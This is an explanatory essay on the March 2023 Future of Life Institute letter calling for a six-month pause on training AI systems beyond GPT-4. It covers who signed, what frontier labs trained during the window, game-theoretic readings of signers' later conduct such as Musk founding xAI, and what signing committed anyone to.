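# What signers of the 2023 AI pause letter did afterwards

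## The pause letter, its signers and the six months that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including leading AI researchers and several heads of AI companies. No general pause followed. Over the next three and a half years some signers founded or financed AI companies, some kept their jobs at the laboratories they had asked to stop, and others went into public campaigning. Whether that later conduct is consistent with having signed depends partly on what other developers did in the six months after the letter.

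### The letter and its timing

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found FLI in 2014. Its staff work on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that his foundation was still a major donor when the letter came out.

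The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not agree on one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market.

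GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could explain mathematical concepts and passed a simulated bar exam in one of OpenAI's internal tests. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after the release.

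Tegmark explained the letter's timing six months later in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said most experts had thought GPT-4's command of language and common knowledge was decades away. He believed that many people were already anxious but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and his main goal was to make it safe to discuss slowing down. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signers by two MIT students, reports that FLI had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before the letter was published. Recruiting therefore began close to GPT-4's release or before it, so the release can't be the whole explanation for the timing.

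Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting a few outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signers learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

The public first saw the letter about a week after its official date of 22 March. Vice reported that it was published on a Tuesday, which was 28 March. A forum post linking to it, Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, is timestamped 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of the 28th in California. FLI had given the text to journalists under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media too early. FLI counted the six months from the date on the letter, so the pause window used here also runs from 22 March to 22 September 2023. Counting from publication would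 move the end by about a week and change nothing in what follows.

### Who signed

Academics formed one large group of signers, and FLI claims in its FAQ that more than 1,500 professors signed. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Other signers included Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and persistent critic of large language models, and the political scientist Danielle Allen.

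According to the same page, more than 1,800 chief executives signed. FLI also described the number of companies able to train models beyond GPT-4 as very small, so the pause could have affected hardly any of these executives' businesses. A few signers did run AI companies. Kahn's (2023) launch-day report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, names Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, another AI lab. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018.

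Far fewer signers worked at the large AI companies, and they were asking their own employers to stop. Vice found signers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft but none from OpenAI.

Campaigners also signed, including Tegmark and Tallinn, as well as Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of social media and AI companies. So did people the public knew for other things, such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang.

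Some of the early signatures were fake. Before the embargo lifted, the list showed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates near the top. Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*) that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Other impostors signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In response, FLI stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could check them, though it kept collecting them. It said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

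For that reason, "signer" here means a person whose signature has been confirmed. The evidence is strong for the best-known signers. Gorrell noted that a Reuters reporter had confirmed Musk's and Mostaque's signatures, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio's and Harari's. A name further down the list is weaker evidence that the person signed.

The backlog of unchecked names probably also explains why published totals disagree. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signers on the morning of 29 March. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) gave more than 1,200 a day later, and Reuters gave more than 1,800 on 31 March. FLI's FAQ, also dated 31 March, lists 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, which together exceed the Reuters total. Either FLI updated its figures later (the FAQ was a live page) or it counted all the names it had received while reporters counted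 only those on display.

In mid-May Marcus told a US Senate hearing that about 27,000 people had signed. Around the same time, Struckman and Kupiec gave a figure of over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) press release of 21 September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), gives only "more than 30,000", so the higher figure may well include submissions that FLI had not checked or later removed. FLI's public counter has also gone down. It stood at 33,705 in February 2026, according to a copy of the page described in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and at 31,810 that August. Removals could explain the drop, since FLI invites people to report signatures added in error. A little over 30,000 is the safest figure.

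### What the labs did between March and September 2023

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time. In the spring of 2023 the clearest examples were OpenAI, whose main backer was Microsoft; Google, which merged its two AI research teams into Google DeepMind that April; and Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQ, FLI suggested using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, although better methods can get more out of the same amount. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the hardware and the training time. It labels this estimate low-precision.

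On the day of the launch, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment for Kahn. A spokesperson for Anthropic called it "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, but did not say that Anthropic would pause. No frontier lab announced a pause in the six months that followed.

By Altman's account, OpenAI was not doing what the letter asked it to stop. Speaking by video link to an event at MIT on 13 April, he complained that an earlier version of the letter had described GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4, as already in training. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. On 16 May he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. That period ran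 to mid-November, well past the end of the pause the letter had proposed. In June he was still saying "We are nowhere close to it", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

Altman did not present any of this as agreement with the letter. He told the senators that its frame was wrong and that he did not want a "calendar clock pause". He cared about audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He pointed out that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and said he saw nothing dangerous enough to stop the company from training the next model. Two weeks later he signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which contained no request for a pause. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) contrasted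 this statement with the pause letter.

The letter had asked for a verifiable pause, but outsiders had only Altman's word for this one. The Decoder noted that Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded in February, from sales of Nvidia's chips, that GPT-5 was already in training. By 13 November Altman was telling the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was working on GPT-5 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans*, 2023), though working on a model does not necessarily mean training it. OpenAI announced only in May 2024 that it was training a successor to GPT-4 (Nover, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*).

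Google's case is clearer. At its developer conference in May 2023, Google (2023) released the language model PaLM 2 and said that its next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training". Google announced the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on 6 December 2023, according to Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*. Epoch AI estimates that it took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-4.

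| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (operations) | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Released 14 March 2023, before the window |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Released September 2023, inside the window |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Announced November 2023, after the window |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Announced November 2023, after the window |
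| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Gemini in training by May 2023; Ultra announced 6 December, after the window |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI derived the Gemini estimate partly from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Google did not say in May which version of Gemini it was training. Still, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as the two largest models in its dataset in April 2024. If training compute is the measure, Google was very probably doing during the six months what the letter asked labs not to do, and had said publicly that the training was under way.

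GPT-4 Turbo is harder to classify. Its estimated compute is too close to GPT-4's for the difference to be meaningful, and FLI never settled what "more powerful" meant.

No model known to have been released in the six months was larger than GPT-4. Falcon-180B, the largest freely downloadable model up to that time, used roughly a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ operations does not include PaLM 2, Claude 2 or Llama 2, the last two of which Anthropic and Meta released in July. xAI, which Musk announced that month, had not yet released anything. Altman's testimony and Google's announcement suggest that ordinary development schedules, rather than observance of the limit, explain the lack of larger models.

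No government imposed the moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, warned that "the world won't wait" and compared an outright stop to sticking one's head in the sand. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." By September FLI could point to other activity, including the Senate hearings, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and plans for an international summit in Britain. In a statement for the same press release, Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

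Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, used the anniversary to accuse AI companies of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. The students Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signers in the spring and received 37 contributions, a small, self-selected sample. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope that the labs would stop for six months.

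## Four readings of the distance between signing and later conduct

When the labs carried on, signers of the pause letter went in several directions, and there are at least four ways to read what they did next in light of what they had signed. The strategic reading is that some signed to slow rivals or gain credit, and that their later conduct shows it. The conditional reading is that signers backed a pause by everyone and had no duty to hold back while their competitors continued. The warning reading is that signers wanted to alert the public and governments, and that people should judge a signature by that aim. The abstention reading, the strictest of the four, is that anyone who thinks the work too dangerous should not take part in it, whatever others do.

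More than one of these readings can fit the same person. Elon Musk comes up under all four because he signed the letter and then launched xAI to compete with OpenAI.

### Signing to slow rivals or gain credit

The bluntest version of the strategic reading is that Musk wanted time to catch up. The first evidence for it is the timing. In mid-April 2023, less than three weeks after the letter, Fortune (2023) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Musk was planning an AI start-up to compete with OpenAI. He launched xAI in July and said two days later that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, pointed out that he launched the company less than six months after signing, and left readers to infer his motive.

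The terms of the letter strengthen this case. During the proposed six-month pause, a company with no model could have hired staff, bought chips and trained its first systems without going near the GPT-4 limit, while OpenAI could not have trained anything stronger than what it already had. Anyone planning an AI company in March 2023 therefore had a commercial reason to sign, whatever they thought about the danger. Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'* reported that Musk had also spent months attacking what he called "woke" AI, and that this fight appeared to have played a part in his call for a pause.

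A signer who stood to gain from a pause may not have signed for that reason. At a technology conference in France in June 2023, Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). If he already thought so in March, he can't have been counting on the letter for a head start. His remark deserves some suspicion because he made it only weeks before launching xAI, but the view would have been ordinary in March. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), published two days after the letter, found that few people in the industry expected a voluntary or compulsory slowdown any time soon. The letter was unlikely to gain him time, but signing required nothing of him, so even a small chance could still have been worth taking.

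Musk added that he had wanted to say "for the record" that he thought there should be a pause. That remark fits better with a milder charge from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. In September 2023, in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, Hoffman accused the letter's authors of "virtue signaling" and of claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. "It hurts the cause," he said. He thought they had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need.

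Hoffman also thought the pause was a bad idea. At a London technology festival that month, he called a blanket six-month pause "anti-humanist", as City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as 'anti-humanist'* reported. According to Business Insider, he said that if people had refused to drive until someone had invented seat belts and crumple zones, they would still be using horses and carriages. He had a stake in the argument as a co-founder of Inflection AI, as Fortune (2023) noted.

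Hoffman's charge of "virtue signaling" counts less against Musk than it first seems to. Hoffman criticised Musk's stance on AI in the week after the letter, according to CoinGape's *LinkedIn Cofounder Criticizes Elon Musk For Stance On AI Tech*, but he aimed that phrase at the letter's writers, who were FLI staff. FLI did not go on to build large models. The charge is also about vanity, and a vain person can still believe every word of the letter.

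If a signer mainly wanted credit, one might expect the warnings to fade once they became commercially awkward. Jacob Fox argued in PC Gamer's *Musk saying 'game on' to AI and creating a Baby Grok* that Musk had eased off his warnings since joining the race, and presumably would not have done so if he still saw a threat. Fox conceded that a person can think something dangerous and join in anyway. Musk also kept giving warnings. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicted that within ten years humans would no longer be in control.

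### Backing a pause only if everyone paused

The wording of the letter, reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, supports the conditional reading. FLI wanted the pause to include every key actor, and it described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", which one lab can't end by stopping alone.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti that the pressure was like everybody driving at full speed towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just past the edge, with thick fog hiding where the edge is. Many of the drivers believe that getting there first will give them enough power to stop the cars right behind them. A driver who brakes alone therefore only lets the others pass. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not sign the letter but made the same point in March 2023, calling the situation "sort of a collective action problem",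 according to Mollman. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who also did not sign, thought a pause made little sense because the research would just happen in China.

Musk made this argument about his own decision. On the day he launched xAI, he told an online audience that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but "it doesn't seem like that is realistic," according to NBC San Diego. Two days later he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like abilities in all areas, looked certain to arrive. He saw two choices, "either be a spectator or a participant", and said a spectator could do little to influence the outcome (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). A participant could create "a competitive alternative that is hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft, he said, according to CMSWire.

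He repeated the line in June 2025 in an interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI* quotes him as saying he had come to realise "it's happening whether I do it or not" and "I'd rather be a participant". He had used the same words in July 2023, with ten weeks of the pause window left, though the 2025 version sounds like a view he reached slowly after years of holding back. So he did not make up the justification years later to cover a change of course, but he already had a company to justify when he first gave it.

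Tegmark's description of the race can be used to support the conditional reading, but he did not think competitive pressure excused anyone for joining the race. In the same interview he complained of a "disturbing defeatism" and compared telling people that superintelligence is inevitable to psychological warfare, in which one side persuades the other that it has already lost.

One of Musk's later posts also fits poorly with the reading that signers raced only because others wouldn't stop. In 2025, in response to a video of Nvidia's chief executive praising how quickly xAI had set up a supercomputer, he wrote, "I resisted AI for too long. Living in denial. Now it is game on." Musk seemed to regret his earlier restraint, whereas a reluctant racer should regret racing. The post is weak evidence, though, because it is a single reply to a compliment.

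### Two labs and two games

A small model makes the conditional reading more precise. Suppose only two labs, A and B, can train a system beyond GPT-4. Each decides once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to each lab, with A's first. They cover everything the lab cares about, including profit and safety, and higher is better.

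| Lab A | Lab B | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Pauses | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Races | Pauses | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The versions differ only in what a lab gains by racing while the other pauses. This is worth 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, the lab's best outcome, but only 2 in the assurance game, less than a joint pause.

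In the prisoner's dilemma, if B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 3 each.

In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. If that probability is *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when *p* is above one half.

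In both versions of the game, a sincere supporter of a joint pause prefers both labs pausing to both labs racing. If such a supporter runs lab A and thinks there is a 10% chance that B will pause, pausing is worth 0.3. Racing is worth 1.3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.1 in the assurance game, so the supporter races in either case. A low estimate was reasonable in 2023. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable", and no frontier lab had said it would stop.

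Suppose next that B credibly promises to pause and lets inspectors watch its data centres, so *p* rises to 90%. In the assurance game, pausing is now worth 2.7 and racing 1.9, so the supporter pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing is also worth 2.7, but racing is worth 3.7, so the supporter carries on racing. A better promise from B would make racing even more attractive.

A penalty would work in the prisoner's dilemma. Any fine worth more than one point makes pausing the better choice whatever B does. With a fine of two points, racing is worth 2 instead of 4 when B pauses, and −1 instead of 1 when B races. A sincere supporter who would break a voluntary agreement should therefore still welcome a law that binds both labs. FLI's letter contained a remedy for each game. It called for a public and verifiable pause, which would give the labs confidence in one another, and for a government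 moratorium if they could not agree. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed the letter, tweeted that there was no realistic way to stop all teams "unless governments step in", but he thought it would be awful policy if they did.

The real situation had more than two players and more than one round. If labs expect to face the same choice repeatedly, the threat of future racing can sustain a pause even in a prisoner's dilemma. This works only if each lab can see what the others are training, and Altman's statement about GPT-5 did not let them see that.

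AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each would still want to race after its rivals had stopped. People often assume they are in one without checking this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from 2026, uses the label because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together and a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both are equally true in the assurance game, where each lab would rather stop if its rivals did.

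Tegmark's interview with Albergotti supports describing the race as either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Lab heads who expect the winner to gain power over everyone else are in a prisoner's dilemma. But Tegmark also argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence that escapes control, everyone goes extinct, Americans and Chinese alike. For a lab head who believes that, racing while others hold back is a bad choice, which makes it an assurance game. Because the payoffs depend on beliefs about the danger, two labs can disagree about which game they are in.

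This means evidence could count against the conditional reading. A signer who sincerely says that advanced AI could end in catastrophe should usually be playing the assurance game. If that signer turned down a credible offer of joint restraint, they either thought the risk was smaller than they said or trusted their own lab far more than any other.

### Signing to sound an alarm

If the letter was a warning, racing afterwards is weak evidence that it was insincere, and the lack of a pause doesn't make it a failure. The Future of Life Institute took this view six months after the letter, writing in a press release that it had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Tegmark told Albergotti that he felt "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". He said that politicians had become comfortable asking questions about AI, and that people from far outside the field were objecting to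 "tech bros" deciding the future. He also cited a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

FLI was judging its own work here, and a group that has missed its stated target has an obvious motive to name a less ambitious one. In September 2023, Axios described a subtle reframing of the original goal when Aguirre said he was "pretty hopeful" that Britain's planned AI summit was now the best bet for "slowing down" development.

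There is better evidence from closer to the time. Pichai guessed in March 2023 that the organisers had probably intended the letter "as a conversation starter", and the low hopes that Struckman and Kupiec found among early signers are consistent with that. Axios said the letter had helped to make deep fears about AI normal to express, and that the debate around it had deepened public unease. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both new and would have worried people without it.

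In Tegmark's version, the warning came with demands. He still wanted a pause, and he asked for an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves new medicines, so that companies would have to show that a system was safe before going further. He said those standards would lead to a pause on some of what was then happening. Aguirre called the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had arranged "not nearly up to the task". He pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow releases when they want to.

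Founding an AI company does not clearly contradict the letter's warning. In a written statement to the U.S. Senate, Tegmark quoted the letter's assurance that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and added that neither he nor FLI thought AI inherently bad. Lobbying against binding safety rules would contradict the warning, because its purpose was to bring about such rules. Musk's position was still consistent with the warning in the summer of 2023, when he repeated his call for strong regulation at the conference in France and described advanced AI as a "risk to the public".

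### Staying out of the work

Campaigners have stated the abstention reading most directly. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job as head of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most powerful systems. A year later its supporters protested in thirteen countries. In San Francisco, some held signs that read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience", a demand that did not depend on what Google or China might do.

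PauseAI's official programme looks much more like the letter. The group wants a coordinated global pause, an international safety agency and binding treaties. Asking governments for a treaty is consistent with asking individuals to resign, but the two demands rest on different arguments. A treaty is meant to change what happens in the world, whereas a person may think it right to resign even if doing so changes very little.

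The best argument for abstention starts from Musk's own claim that AI development is happening whether he takes part or not. Every founder, investor and engineer in the field can say the same, and if all of them treat it as a reason to take part, their combined work makes it happen. Each may be replaceable, but someone who believes the work could end in catastrophe and does it anyway is still partly responsible for the result.

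The choice Musk described, between being a spectator and being a participant, also leaves out people who influence AI without building it. Tegmark trained no large models, but if Axios was right, he helped change how governments and voters talked about AI. Musk himself was already involved in AI when he signed the letter.

The objection to this is that if everyone who worries about the danger leaves, the people who don't worry will do the work. Musk's hope of building something better than the existing labs is one form of this objection. Kyle Kosic, who had left OpenAI for xAI, gave another when he told McBride and Metz he thought the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". His argument would favour starting a new lab even if nobody had proposed a pause, so it is awkward for a signer to use, especially since Kosic was looking forward to more competition and FLI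 had asked for less racing.

The letter also did not ask signers to abstain from AI work. FLI was content for other AI research to go on, so a signer who kept a job at a lab did not go against its request. That signer would be inconsistent only if they also believed the work was too dangerous to do at all, and a signature alone doesn't establish that. Hinton's case shows that leaving a lab and supporting a pause can be very different positions. He left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, but he thought the call for a pause made no sense.

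### Where the readings part

One disagreement is over what a signature promised. The letter is a request to labs, and the conditional and warning readings hold only if it is nothing more. If signing also implied a promise about the signer's own conduct, Musk's launch of a competitor within the pause window is much harder to defend. The abstention reading depends on what the signer believed about the danger, not on any promise, and that belief would have had the same moral weight if the person had never signed.

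The strategic and warning readings differ over what signers intended, and public statements are weak evidence of that. Musk's remark that he wanted to go on record is equally consistent with wanting to warn people and with wanting credit. Private messages or sworn testimony about his plans in March 2023 would be stronger evidence than any interview he gave after xAI was founded.

The most useful evidence would be how signers responded to an offer of restraint, but the pause window produced almost no such evidence. Representative Mike Gallagher, who joined Musk's online discussion on the day xAI launched, described the consensus in Congress as "we sort of practically can't pause", according to Wasson and Cohen. With no offer to accept or refuse, sincere supporters in either game would have raced, and so would purely strategic signers. The events of 2026 are a better test. More than 1,200 employees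 of leading AI companies have petitioned for an international way to slow development, and OpenAI has paused some of its work, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Whether one person's abstention would have mattered depends on who the person was. A lab can usually replace an engineer who resigns, but a founder with Musk's money can add a whole competitor. xAI began with twelve people, including Musk, and most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. Each new lab is also one more party that has to agree before anyone can rely on a joint pause. In the assurance game, an extra party can tip the others from pausing to racing when their confidence is already close to the threshold. In 2023 that confidence was far below the threshold, so Musk's staying out would probably not have produced a pause, though it would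 have left one fewer lab to bring into a later pause.

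## What a signature committed anyone to

Signing the pause letter committed most signers to very little. FLI addressed its requests to AI labs and governments, and only a few signers ran a lab or had any say in one. Anyone who accuses a signer of going back on the letter therefore has to say what that person had committed to do.

### Whom the letter addresses

The Future of Life Institute asked "all AI labs" to pause and, failing that, governments to impose a moratorium. It wanted the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and a system for tracking large pools of computing power.

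The letter does not specify what a signer should do. The form beneath it invites readers to "demonstrate your support" by adding their names. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (29 March 2023) called the letter a petition, which is a good description because a person who signs a petition backs a request to somebody else. The request applies to signers only if they are also among its recipients.

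One sentence in the letter applies beyond the six-month pause, since it has no end date and doesn't mention GPT-4. In it, FLI wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Struckman and Kupiec took this to be the letter's thesis. A signer who trained a large model in 2025 was not defying the six-month request, which had expired, but needed good grounds for thinking the model safe if they still held to that principle.

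### What "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) left open whether a model's power meant its training compute or its measured ability. The letter leans towards compute, since it objects to "ever-larger" models and quotes with approval OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute. In its FAQ, FLI replaced "more powerful" with "larger" and suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold, but gave no figure.

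Outsiders can check compute early, which is its main advantage as a limit. Tegmark told Albergotti that very few companies make the necessary chips and that the data centres are large enough to detect from space. Ability is harder to use as a limit because nobody can test it until the lab has finished the training that FLI asked it not to do.

But a model is dangerous because of its abilities, and these can improve without more compute. In the same interview Tegmark said it was physically possible to match GPT-4 with vastly less hardware, since the human brain does comparably difficult things on about 20 watts. He found the trend towards smaller, more efficient models "even more scary". According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, though GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments. A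 compute limit set between those two final runs would have blocked the older GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

A lab that wanted to comply in 2023 also had to guess which models would count as more powerful than GPT-4, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Meyer reported Altman's complaint that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but OpenAI's secrecy was part of the problem. This uncertainty does little to excuse Google, since Epoch AI estimated that Gemini Ultra used much more training compute than GPT-4. It matters more for models whose rank depends on the measure used. Anyone judging Grok-1, the first model from Musk's xAI, against the letter has to choose a measure first.

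The GPT-4 threshold also became outdated quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month. FLI had proposed the threshold when hardly any company could reach it. Holding signers to it in 2025 would mean enforcing a limit that FLI never designed to last that long.

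Supporters of a pause noticed how little the proposal specified. Davidmanheim (2023) argued in *What's in a Pause?* that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little if it has no details. He wrote it for an online debate that September among people worried about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant, although there was some agreement that governments would have to ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as the amount used for GPT-4.

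*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from the research group GovAI, is much more exact about when a pause would start and end. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model turns out to have them, its developer and the others all stop training, and they resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. FLI's letter has a starting date and a minimum length, but no test for when a lab could resume. If Davidmanheim is right, a signature on such a letter is weak evidence of which actual policy the signer would have accepted, and is therefore hard to contradict.

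### A pause by everyone, or a moratorium

FLI did not say who would verify the pause or name the "key actors" it had to include, though the FAQ narrows them to the largest AI development efforts.

The letter's wording leaves room for dispute over whether one lab's duty to pause depended on the others pausing too. The opening request calls on all labs to pause immediately and makes no exception for a lab whose rivals carry on, so a lab head who signed was asking their own company, among others, to stop. But the next sentence describes the pause FLI had in mind as a joint one.

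The Future of Life Institute's FAQ supports the conditional reading. FLI wrote that the labs probably wanted to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. It said its central hope was that the racing companies would stop and coordinate instead. But FLI published the FAQ on 31 March, after many people had signed, with a disclaimer that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. The FAQ is therefore good evidence of what the organisers meant, but weaker evidence of what other signers agreed to.

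Neither document permits a lab to race if the joint pause fails. FLI's remedy for that failure was the government moratorium. A signer who relies on the conditional reading should therefore still want governments to stop the labs, since the labs would not stop together.

FLI said little about how a moratorium would work. The letter gives no length for it, names no governments and does not define "quickly". The prospects for one were also poor. On 29 March Britain published plans for AI that promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", as GBH reported. FLI's advice to governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), came out three weeks after the date on the letter. Its seven recommendations, which Stein-Perlman (2023) listed in *FLI report*, include compulsory outside audits, national AI agencies and regulated access to computing power, but not a moratorium.

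### Who could break the letter's terms

A lab head who signed could breach the letter by training a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the proposed six-month pause. The breach would have been clear if rivals had stopped or credibly offered to. Neither happened, so a lab head who went ahead would have ignored the opening request but could cite the letter's statement that the pause should include all key actors. The request did not cover founding a company, hiring researchers, training smaller models or selling existing products. Lobbying against a moratorium would contradict the letter more clearly than any of these. FLI listed independent audits and liability for harm among the minimum requirements for governing AI, so lobbying against either would also be a clearer contradiction, even long after the six months ended.

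Signers could keep working at an AI lab without going against the letter, and employees do not usually decide what their lab trains. Working on a larger successor to GPT-4 during the proposed pause was more awkward, because those signers were helping with what they had asked their employer to stop. FLI had, however, asked the lab to make that decision. Safety research was consistent with the letter, which calls for more work on making existing systems safe and easier to interpret.

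The letter does not mention investors. Investing in an AI company, or keeping shares bought years earlier, breaks none of its terms. An investor would come close to a breach by financing a particular training run above the limit during the proposed pause, or by using a board seat to argue against pausing.

Most of the 30,000 or so signers were outsiders, such as historians or retired physicists, who had nothing to pause. They could keep using ChatGPT without being inconsistent, and could contradict the letter only by opposing what it asked of others.

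### What early signers expected

The best evidence of what signers thought they were doing comes from a study Struckman and Kupiec published in June 2023. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 people. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

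Few respondents had much hope of a pause, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed had expected one. Some did want one, including Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, who thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit".

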